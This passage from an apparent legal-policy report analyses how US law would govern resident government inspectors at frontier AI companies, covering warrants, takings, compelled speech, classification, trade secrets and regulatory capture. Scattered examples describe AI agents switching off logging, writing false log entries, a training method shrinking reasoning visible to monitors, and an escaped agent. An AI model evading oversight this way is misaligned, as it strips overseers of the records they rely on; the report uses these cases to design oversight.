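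The government would find it harder to prove that warrantless inspections are necessary. The Court let officers inspect junkyards without warrants because stolen parts pass through them quickly, so inspections must be a surprise. Evidence inside an AI company can disappear even faster. At OpenAI, some records of the agents' activity were lost when their computing environments reset. But *Patel* rejected the claim that hotels would falsify their records if they had time to object, since officers could get a warrant without notice or guard the records. A developer could argue that requiring it to keep logs for 84 days, combined with quarterly visits under warrants, would catch most of what a resident inspector would. The government would reply that an agent can switch off logging or write false entries, and that only someone on site would notice in time. A court would probably accept the government's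 argument for live systems and recent logs, but not for payroll files.

The Act would fail the remaining condition because it doesn't provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. It does give clear notice, since a company with a resident inspector knows to expect inspections. Stationing an inspector at every company also removes officials' discretion over whom to visit, which was a flaw in the Los Angeles rule. But the Act doesn't limit what the inspector may examine or why. The junkyard law restricted officers to business hours, to the required records, and to the vehicles and parts that those records should cover. Under the Frontier Inspection Act, an inspector could read a researcher's private messages at midnight without giving a reason.

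A permanent government presence is not necessarily unconstitutional. *Burger* upheld a law with no cap on the number of visits, and *Biswell* approved of frequent, unannounced ones. It is less clear whether a continuous search still counts as an inspection. The closest case concerns Maine's lobster boats, whose owners must carry a device that reports their location every minute, even when a boat is docked or on a family trip, according to the Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*. The regional federal appeals court upheld the rule under *Burger*.

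A lobsterman asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Manhattan Institute's supporting brief, *Thompson v. Wilson*, argues that *Burger* allows warrantless inspections but not warrantless surveillance. The lower court's ruling would help an AI agency only a little. Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains that the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, but an AI company would certainly contest that description of its own industry. A boat's position is also far less revealing than a company's internal messages.

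### A version that could survive *Patel*

Congress could redraft the Act so that it would not depend on the exception. The new version would need to give companies a chance to object before any penalty, provide for warrants when a company refuses entry, and make access a condition of a license.

| Subject | First draft | Redraft | Cases behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Order to every developer | License to train models above the threshold, which lists the inspector's rights | *Biswell*, *Cedar Point* |
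| Scope | Any record or model | Agents' command logs, incident tickets, monitoring systems, computing records and models in internal use | *Burger* |
| Hours | Any time | Whenever those systems are running | *Burger* |
| Objection to a demand | Prosecution | Company preserves the material; an administrative judge rules within three working days; no penalty before the ruling | *Patel* |
| Refusal of entry | Prosecution | Administrative warrant, without notice if necessary | *Camara*, *Barlow's* |
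| Emergency | No special rule | Immediate entry if a model is causing serious harm | *Patel* |

The redraft would also exclude legal advice, personnel files and customers' conversations. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) questions whether the administrative search doctrine should support regulators' growing demands that technology companies such as Uber and Airbnb hand over data on individuals. An AI company may hold far more intimate data than a ride-hailing company does, and an inspector checking on AI agents rarely needs it.

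In the earlier example, an agent switches off a logging tool on Tuesday night, and an engineer files a ticket on Wednesday morning. Under the redraft, the inspector reads the ticket that day and demands the agent's full transcript and working files. Most companies would hand them over. If this one objects that the files reveal an unannounced training method, it must preserve them while the judge considers the objection, and the judge rules by the following Monday.

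The duty to preserve evidence matters more than the speed of the ruling. Without it, the company could lose the files before the ruling by letting the AI agent's environment reset. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that an officer could guard a hotel register until the hearing. Unlike a hotel register, an AI company's systems may delete temporary files automatically, so the law should require the company to stop the deletion as soon as it receives a demand.

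A warrant could not authorize inspectors to stay on site permanently, because it permits only a limited search with an end date. Continuous presence would have to be a condition of the developer's license. *Biswell* supports this, but the Court was describing a trade that it already considered pervasively regulated. It has never held that any business gives up its right to insist on a warrant by accepting a license. If a court struck down the license condition, inspectors could still use demands and repeated warrants. The law should say expressly that these powers would survive such a ruling.

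The government can also obtain consent through pressure without a statute. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) suggests that the threat of export controls underlies the federal testing program. Coerced consent is invalid under the Fourth Amendment, so a company that let inspectors in after such a threat could argue that its agreement did not count. The government would answer that warning a company about a lawful power is not coercion, but that argument works only if the export order itself is lawful. Companies may never sue, since doing so would risk the export controls they consented to avoid.

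### When a right of entry takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". When a rule only limits how owners use their property, courts decide whether it is a taking by weighing its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A physical takeover of property by the government is always a taking, however small, so courts skip the weighing.

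*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, during as many as four 30-day periods a year. Cedar Point, a strawberry grower, challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the state had taken the growers' right to exclude people from their land, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The limits on the organizers' access did not change the result, because the Court saw no reason to treat a right of entry for 364 days a year differently from one for 365.

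California's rule allowed at most 360 hours of access a year. An inspector who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks would spend 1,920 hours on a developer's premises, more than five times as many. On hours alone, the case for a taking would be much stronger.

The Court described three kinds of entry that are not takings. The first is an isolated trespass. The second is an entry that property law has long allowed, such as a reasonable search, so an inspection that satisfies the Fourth Amendment should usually not be a taking. The third is access that the government requires in return for a benefit such as a permit, provided the access is suitably connected to the benefit. The Court expected this third exception to protect most health and safety inspections.

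The union rule fell outside these exceptions partly because Chief Justice John Roberts saw no connection between the organizers' access and any benefit the growers received or any danger to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California farms can keep union organizers off private land* (2021). An AI inspector would be there because of a risk to the public, which is a strong reason to expect a different result.

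Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, worried that the new categories would bring disputes over ordinary inspections, from food plants to preschools. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works Unconstitutional Taking* treats that concern as serious and the effect on environmental and health programs as unclear. An AI law would be among the harder cases because its inspectors would be on site permanently.

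The benefit exception also depends on what counts as a benefit. A developer could argue that it may train a model on its own computers anyway, so permission to continue is not a benefit that it should have to give something up for. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports that argument. The government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and claimed that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court held that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for constitutional rights. But it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, whose makers can be required to give the government safety data in return for permission to sell. The outcome for AI would therefore depend partly on whether judges consider frontier models more like ordinary produce or dangerous pesticides.

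Requiring developers to give inspectors permanent office space raises a separate problem, because it may be a taking of property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a cable company's wires on a New York apartment building were a taking because they were permanent, even though they took up very little space. Nuclear plants provide rent-free offices for government inspectors as a condition of their licenses. If a law required AI developers to do the same, but not as a condition of a license, the government would probably owe them rent.

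Paying the developer for office space would be the easy solution, since the Constitution allows takings if the owner is compensated. At an assumed $100 per square foot a year, 1,000 square feet for a team would cost $100,000 annually. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) recommends that AI laws include a procedure for claiming compensation, because courts are then less likely to strike down the whole statute. The paper addresses disclosure rules that expose trade secrets, which count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but a claims procedure would serve the same purpose for office space. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress include language tying access to a government benefit or to long-standing limits on property rights.

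Supervising a company remotely avoids most of these constitutional limits. *Cedar Point* concerned people entering land, and sending incident tickets to a government office does not require anyone to enter the premises. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, because the tickets are private records, like the hotel registers in *Patel*.

### Compelled speech and mandatory testing

The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that the judge thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech, which has weaker protection. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge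 as seeing a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point.

The main reply to xAI relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. The Institute for Law & AI explains that under *Zauderer*, the government can generally require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A friend-of-the-court brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the training-data summaries fit this rule. The Knight Institute's brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), stresses that transparency lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

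An inspection law would raise a narrower First Amendment issue, since the company would show information to officials without publishing it, but confidentiality does not remove the problem entirely. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked another California rule that required online companies to write reports on whether their services might harm children. The court objected that the rule made companies express opinions about harmful content.

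These cases favor inspection over written reports. Reading an existing command log does not compel anyone to speak, and questioning an engineer about a six-hour gap in the log is little different from questioning any witness. Requiring a company to write its own assessment of catastrophic risk, as some state laws do in part, comes closer to compelling an opinion. A careful statute would require companies to provide records, measurements and access to models, and leave the judgment about danger to the inspector.

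Developers could also claim that the model itself is speech and that compulsory testing burdens it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over export licenses for encryption software, in which courts protected source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning did not extend to object code, which machines run. Weights are even less expressive, since people do not read them to learn a programmer's ideas. However, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

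A testing requirement alone does not stop a company from releasing its model. If the law makes release depend on passing the test, it becomes a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a rule as an administrative licensing system, which can survive if it has enough procedural protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders and its expedited hearing would help it meet a similar test.

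Giving an inspector the power to stop researchers from publishing their findings would be much harder to defend under the Constitution. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Business premises in European law

European law also protects business premises but relies more on review after the inspection. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's member states, protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 8 to company offices and ruled against France, whose competition officials had raided road-building firms without a judge's approval and with few other safeguards.

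The EU's top court accepted inspections without a judge's prior approval in *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), because companies could challenge them fully afterward. It still annulled two of the three inspection decisions in that case, because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before the first search and they found documents about it that the order did not cover. An EU inspector at an AI company could therefore start without a warrant, but would have to stay within the inspection's stated purpose.

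## Security clearances, classified briefings and trade secrets

A government inspector at a frontier developer would know classified information that the company's engineers are not allowed to hear, and would learn trade secrets valuable to rival companies. Classification rules restrict information whose release could harm national security. Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Together, these laws and rules determine what the inspector may disclose and to whom.

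### Clearances, cleared companies and secure rooms

Presidents set the classification rules by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they expect its release to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

A person can see classified information only if they have a personnel clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. A clearance records that an agency has investigated the person and judged them trustworthy. Need to know means that they require the particular information for an authorized government purpose, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. For example, an analyst who tracks Russian hackers cannot browse classified test results for Google's newest model out of curiosity.

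An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor anyone applying for a clearance. Investigators look at the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, which often takes many months. Clearances go to US citizens, though foreign nationals with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, no higher than Secret. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so officials may be unable to brief the person who best understands a model's weakness.

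A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to handle classified information. The clearance is the government's finding that the company, as an organization, can be trusted with that information. The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, sets the rules. The company needs a sponsor with a legitimate reason to share classified information with it, and its senior manager and security officers must hold personal clearances. Officials also examine foreign ownership. A company with a small foreign shareholder may need only a board resolution, while a foreign parent company may have to hand control of the cleared business to American directors.

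The most sensitive intelligence may be discussed only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room with alarms, soundproofing and no personal phones. SCIFs suit conversations better than tests of frontier models, which run on large clusters of chips in data centers. If an official typed a classified question into a model on the company's ordinary servers, the question would end up in the company's logs, and security staff would have to find and erase every copy. To use classified questions on an unreleased model, officials must either bring the weights into a classified data center or get a data center at the company approved for classified work.

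### Why officials hold back threats and test results

Suppose American intelligence intercepts a message showing that a foreign spy service has recruited a contractor at an AI developer. Giving the company the contractor's name would help it protect its model weights. But if the company fires the contractor the next day, the spy service may realize that someone is reading its messages. Officials can instead withhold the source and give a vaguer warning, such as advice to recheck contractors with access to a certain system. The company then has to decide how much to disrupt its work over a threat it cannot assess.

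Test results raise a similar problem. Executive Order 14409, the June order on model testing, classifies the benchmark for hacking ability and tells agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A good hacking test may use software flaws that the National Security Agency knows about and has not disclosed. Leaked questions would also make the test less reliable, because developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Because the benchmark is classified, an uncleared researcher might learn that a model is above the threshold but not which skill put it there, and so could not design a safeguard for that skill.

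In an emergency, the classification rules let agency heads share classified information with uncleared people to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. Officials could use this exception during a serious attack by an escaped AI agent, but not to explain a routine test result.

The June order also set up an unclassified route by telling the Treasury and the security agencies to join the AI industry in forming a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches. A company can install a patch without knowing how the government found the flaw, but no equivalent exists for a model's dangerous ability.

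### What cleared liaisons and briefings can fix

A cleared liaison is a person with a security clearance who passes classified information between a company and the government. A developer would nominate several employees, and an agency would clear them before any crisis, because the review window in the June order lasts at most 30 days, which is usually too short to clear anyone. Officials could then brief the liaisons in a secure room, and the liaisons could have the company block an account, replace stolen credentials or delay a launch.

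Developers already employ people suited to this work. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence to defend against foreign spies. However, former intelligence officers lose access to classified information when they change jobs, and they cannot regain it until their new employer has a sponsor.

A liaison with a clearance cannot tell uncleared colleagues the classified reasons for a request. If a classified test showed that a model could attack the controllers in water plants, for example, the liaison might ask the safety team to block questions about those controllers. But the team would need to know which questions are dangerous and which come from ordinary plant engineers. Officials could clear a few members of the team or write an unclassified description with enough detail to build a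 filter.

The second approach has worked at least once. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's staff, so the engineers did not need to know how to build a bomb. The filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Nuclear weapons are a favorable case, though, because the government has decades of experience in deciding what it can say about them.

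Stix and colleagues propose that developers set tiers of staff access to their most advanced internal systems, possibly with security clearance as one criterion. They also recommend that developers share safety information about those systems with cleared staff.

Liaisons and briefings give the government weak access to a company's information. The liaison works for the company and learns what colleagues choose to pass on. A classified briefing lets a developer describe a break-in in detail without helping other attackers, but officials still hear the company's account. They need a right to see the underlying records to check it. A resident inspector with a clearance could explain a threat to the company's cleared staff and then look at the logs.

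Classification can also keep test results from allies. If the US government marked a result as closed to all foreign nationals, Britain's AISI could not see it, even if the US and British institutes had both tested the same model.

### What changes when a test result is classified

Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. Model weights that a company trained with its own money normally meet none of these tests, and lending the government a copy for evaluation does not change that. The results of the government's evaluation do meet one of the tests, because federal staff produced them.

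If the NSA finds that a model can break into a particular military network and classifies the finding, the company's uncleared staff may not see it, and a briefed liaison may not repeat it to them. But classification does not itself stop the company from using, selling or publishing the model. Officials would need another power, such as export controls, to stop its release. If the company's engineers discover the same ability in their own tests, that discovery is generally private information, which they may discuss with one another.

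If an agency fine-tunes a copy of a company's model on classified documents, the new weights may contain classified information. The agency must protect that copy accordingly, but the company's original stays unclassified.

Information about nuclear weapons is subject to a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons, and about producing and using the materials that fuel them, as "restricted data". It is secret from the moment someone creates it, even a private citizen with no government funding, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government used this rule to get a federal injunction that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

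A similar rule for AI would make weights secret once a model became dangerous enough. Every engineer who handled them would need a clearance, most foreign researchers would have to leave the project, and publishing the weights would be a crime. It would also be hard to define what was secret. Restricted data covers a subject, and a physicist usually knows when a calculation falls within it, but a general model's hacking skill is spread over billions of weights that also help it write emails.

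If a model produced a workable bomb design during testing, the existing rule would arguably make the design restricted data, and it would be on the company's unclassified servers. This is a good reason for cleared Department of Energy staff to run the riskiest tests of models' nuclear knowledge.

### How the law protects what a company hands over

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. A convicted employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job. The Supreme Court has held that the Act applies to an agency's official decisions as well as to leaks, so an agency head's approval alone does not make it legal to publish a secret. But Congress can authorize disclosure in another law.

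The Trade Secrets Act does not cover most contractors, so it would not cover the staff of a licensed private verifier unless Congress extended it. It also does not cover state officials, such as those who receive California's confidential summaries. The next section of the criminal code, on bank examinations, applies to examiners "public or private" who reveal the names of a bank's borrowers. Congress could copy that wording for AI.

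The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a developer's competitors, request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information they obtained from someone else. For more than forty years, courts usually asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked how much each grocery store took in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It left open whether the assurance is essential. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, agencies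 should now treat information as confidential under department guidance if its owner normally keeps it private and nothing suggested at the time of submission that the government would publish it.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have kept a requirement of genuine economic harm. He wrote that a tool for examining dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it ...". His objection has some force for AI testing, where companies and officials may both prefer secrecy.

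The exemption covers information that an agency obtains from a company, but courts have generally not applied it to information the government produces itself. A company's training recipe would qualify, but a government tester's finding that a model switched off its logging tool in three of fifty runs might not, unless releasing it would reveal something the company had supplied. A separate exemption covers bank supervisors' examination reports, but AI supervisors have no such exemption. An agency that wanted to keep an embarrassing test result private would therefore have a reason to classify it, although the classification order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

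### Why the promise mattered in the Monsanto case

Even lawful disclosure may cost the government money. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million to produce and had given to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides registered. The agency could use the data when judging rivals' applications and could release some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment and that disclosure can destroy it, because its value lies in competitors not having it.

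Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing beyond the Trade Secrets Act | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and the company was not fully compensated |
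| After September 30, 1978 | Limited protection, with most safety data open to the public | No |

The Court reasoned that a company could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered. It said the Trade Secrets Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality" because the Act punishes only unauthorized disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in a partial dissent that releasing the pre-1972 data would also be a taking, partly because the Act itself gave companies a reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

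Monsanto could claim compensation, but it could not stop the program. An AI law could likewise state from the start which findings officials may publish. If Congress promised developers complete secrecy to win their cooperation, a later Congress that wanted to warn the public might have to pay them.

A developer could argue that the comparison fails because Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of individual cigarette brands. The lead opinion found that the tobacco companies had received nothing comparable in return. A law that tied disclosure to a license to train or release models would be legally safer than one that simply demanded secrets.

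The June order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in the voluntary testing program, but it also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that wanted protection under Monsanto would need a promise in the framework or in its own agreement. The government has published neither, so the public cannot tell whether officials could disclose a dangerous finding without owing the company compensation.

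### A training method on a whiteboard

Suppose a Commerce Department inspector, on the way to a meeting at a developer's office, sees a new training method on a whiteboard. The method rewards a model for reaching correct answers with less written reasoning, and the company believes it will halve the cost of training. The inspector notices that it will also leave less text for monitors that read the model's reasoning.

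The method is a trade secret but not classified, since private employees invented it with private money. The inspector had legal access to the room, so seeing the board was not wrongful. Under current federal law, the people the inspector could tell would be roughly these:

| Listener | What the inspector may say |
|---|---|
| Supervisor and colleagues on the same case | The method and the concern, as far as their work requires |
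| Inspectors at a rival developer | The concern, and the method only if their official duties require it |
| Another federal agency | Whatever a law or sharing agreement permits |
| The agency's inspector general | Both, if the inspector believes the agency is ignoring a danger |
| A rival's engineers or a journalist | Neither, if it would reveal the method |

The second row is the least certain. In *Monsanto*, the Court found that the Trade Secrets Act gives no assurance that an agency won't use the data itself. A stricter statute could bar inspectors from carrying one developer's methods to another.

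Writing down the whole method is lawful but unwise, because the note becomes a government record. A better note would read: "New training stage may shorten visible reasoning. Request monitor detection rates before and after." This includes enough for a supervisor to order a follow-up but little a rival could use. If officials later need the formula, they can read it on the company's computers.

A rival might then request all records of the inspection. The agency would have to notify the developer, which could object and, if that failed, sue to prevent release. The whiteboard method would almost certainly be exempt from release. But if the inspector had added a comparison with a classified NSA test, that part of the note could become classified, and the engineer who invented the method would not be allowed to read it.

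The Trade Secrets Act may not protect the method once the inspector has left the government and joined a rival. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and knew that the disclosure was forbidden, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act would clearly cover an inspector who passed on the method before leaving. It is doubtful whether it covers a first disclosure made after leaving, because its main clause applies to a person "being" a federal employee, while a clause on private staff lent to agencies covers anyone who "is or was" assigned there.

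Other laws fill part of the gap. Stealing a trade secret for someone else's commercial benefit is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the developer could sue both the former inspector and the rival. A court could order them not to use the method, but federal trade-secret law does not let the court block the inspector's new job merely because of what the inspector knows. The EU's treaties set a clearer rule for its officials, who must protect business secrets even after they leave office.

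Misuse would be difficult to prove, because the inspector could help the new employer without copying a formula. A remark that an approach is worth trying, or that another company wasted three months on it, could save the employer a great deal of money without leaving evidence.

Requiring inspectors to wait before joining any developer would reduce this risk. If a method lost half its commercial value every six months, it would keep a quarter of that value after a one-year wait. Charnock and colleagues suggest putting cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts. However, California, where most frontier developers are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from working in their profession. A federal statute could override that rule, but the wait would make recruitment harder unless the government paid inspectors during it.

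### What outsiders lose

When findings are confidential, the people they are meant to protect cannot check them. In September ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework for testing models. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public.

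The groups also argued that selective secrecy favors large companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings on the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported the industry's worry that companies left out of the briefings might not join the voluntary reviews because they knew too little about them. The government would then see fewer models. A letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework instead.

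When inspectors' findings stay secret, other developers miss useful warnings. If an inspector discovers that a common monitoring tool misses a certain trick, several companies probably have the same weakness. Publishing it at once would help attackers, but keeping it in one company's file leaves the others exposed. Software companies have long dealt with such flaws by telling affected firms privately, setting a deadline for repairs and then publishing. Inspectors could do the same if the law let them share a safety lesson without revealing the company's methods. The Commerce Department's testing center, which has stopped publishing its evaluations of particular systems, gives outsiders few such lessons.

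ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a compromise on disclosing how far AI has automated a developer's research. Companies would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of an important change. The government would publish one combined report a year. It would also use the combined findings of its inspections to update the safety standards that every developer must meet, so companies could benefit from each other's failures without seeing the files.

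Combined figures protect secrets poorly when few companies contribute. If two developers report the share of their research that AI performs and the government publishes the average, each can double the average and subtract its own figure to get the other's. With five companies, each learns only the average of the other four. The government could publish ranges or delay publication, but either would make the report less useful to the public.

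### Inspectors' files as a target for spies

An agency that inspects every frontier developer would hold some of each company's most valuable secrets. Federal agencies have failed to protect comparable records. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on about 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for clearances. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had read its staff's emails, which contained sensitive information about the banks it supervises. Some large banks reportedly responded by sending the agency less information electronically, so poor security can also reduce a regulator's access to information.

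Giving inspectors access to a secret adds more risk when few people already know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For a method known to 200 researchers, this is 87%, and telling 20 officials raises it to 89%. For a method known to five people, telling the same 20 officials raises it from 5% to 22%. The 1% figure is invented, but the comparison supports strict need-to-know limits for the most closely held secrets and looser ones for information already widely shared within the company.

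Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work on site can be easier to secure than remote ones, because the company controls the building and the devices. But on-site evaluators may see secrets unrelated to their task, so the paper suggests vetting and supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take off site.

Inspectors can also keep proof of what a document contained without keeping the document. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. An inspector could read the whiteboard method's test results on a company laptop, take only the hash back to the agency, and require the company to preserve the original. If a dispute arose a year later, officials could use the hash to check that the company had produced the same file. A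 spy who broke into the agency would find only the hash, and could not feasibly reconstruct a long file from it.

If inspectors read documents on the company's systems, the documents and a record of who opened them stay there. Managers could use that record to guess what an inspector suspected. This is a reasonable tradeoff for routine monitoring because it keeps secrets out of government databases. To investigate the company itself, officials would need their own copies, stored on a separate system that only the investigating team could open.

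## Regulatory capture of inspectors

When inspection findings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is well run or its inspector is lenient, because they hear nothing in either case. Persistent leniency may be a sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and actions. One bad decision does not meet this definition, nor does leniency caused by a small budget or instructions from Congress, unless the industry arranged them.

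The public interest is the hardest part of the definition of capture to specify. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. The United States has no federal safety statute for frontier AI, so critics who accuse American testers of leniency have no agreed legal standard to judge them by.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency, and weak if the regulation still does some good. A somewhat lenient AI inspector who makes a company preserve its logs is probably worth having, but one whose approval persuades everyone else to stop scrutinizing the company may be worse than none.

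Some scholars think people diagnose regulatory capture too quickly. An 1892 letter is often cited as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the first federal railroad regulator, because he expected the regulator to adopt the railroads' views as it aged. But the letter contains only a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the outcome, not evidence of how the regulator behaved.

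### Material, informational and cultural capture

Material capture works through jobs and money. An inspector softens a finding in the hope of a job at the company, or an auditing firm does so to keep a client.

Informational capture happens when a regulator knows only what the company tells it. Without lying, the company can choose which records to show, or supply so many that nobody finds the important one. Some dependence is unavoidable, because companies know more about their business than regulators do. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study of financial regulation, points out that this makes it hard to judge objectively whether a close relationship is essential or corrupting.

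In cultural capture, the inspector comes to see things as the company does. According to ProMarket's summary of work by the legal scholar James Kwak, this happens because regulators tend to adopt the views of people they consider part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. None of this requires a bribe or a job offer, and it may not even require effort by the company. Capture without such effort falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, but it is no safer for the public.

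Cultural capture is also the hardest kind to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says it is hard to separate from ideology, since a regulator may sincerely have believed in light regulation all along. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that any regulatory decision can be fully explained in several ways.

Different explanations for a lenient report would nevertheless leave different evidence.

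| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Material capture | Leniency increases near a job offer or contract renewal, and is absent toward companies that can offer neither |
| Informational capture | Findings get worse when inspectors pull the records themselves |
| Cultural capture | Inspectors flag a problem in an anonymous file but excuse it when they know whose file it is |
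| Lack of skill | Inspectors miss the same problems at every company, and training reduces the misses |
| Honest cooperation | Contact is friendly, but unfavorable findings still reach the final report and the company fixes them |

Mistakes that favor the company do not prove bias, because unskilled inspectors mostly err by overlooking problems. Having inspectors grade anonymized records is a better test, and AI companies' records suit it fairly well. An agency could remove names from agent transcripts, mix transcripts from several developers and ask inspectors to grade them. The anonymity would be imperfect, since an experienced inspector might recognize a model's style.

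### Examiners at the New York Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banking companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. It let him speak to anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret.

According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), Beim's report described how managers weakened findings through layers of vetting and a demand for consensus. Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict a superior, and some staff thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up.

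Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as one of these experts in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* made public in 2014. In one recording, examiners discuss a Goldman deal that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady, and a colleague worries that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information in the future.

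The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra because of her findings, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on why she was fired. At a U.S. Senate hearing that November, a senator also cited troubling reports from former employees about the team that examined JPMorgan Chase.

Beim's findings are consistent with cultural capture, but also with ordinary bureaucratic caution, which can weaken a report without any influence from a bank. The recorded worry about Goldman's goodwill is stronger evidence of capture, because these examiners had legal power to demand documents yet still behaved as if they depended on the bank's willingness to talk. An AI law that gave inspectors a right to every record would not remove the temptation to protect a developer's goodwill.

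### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

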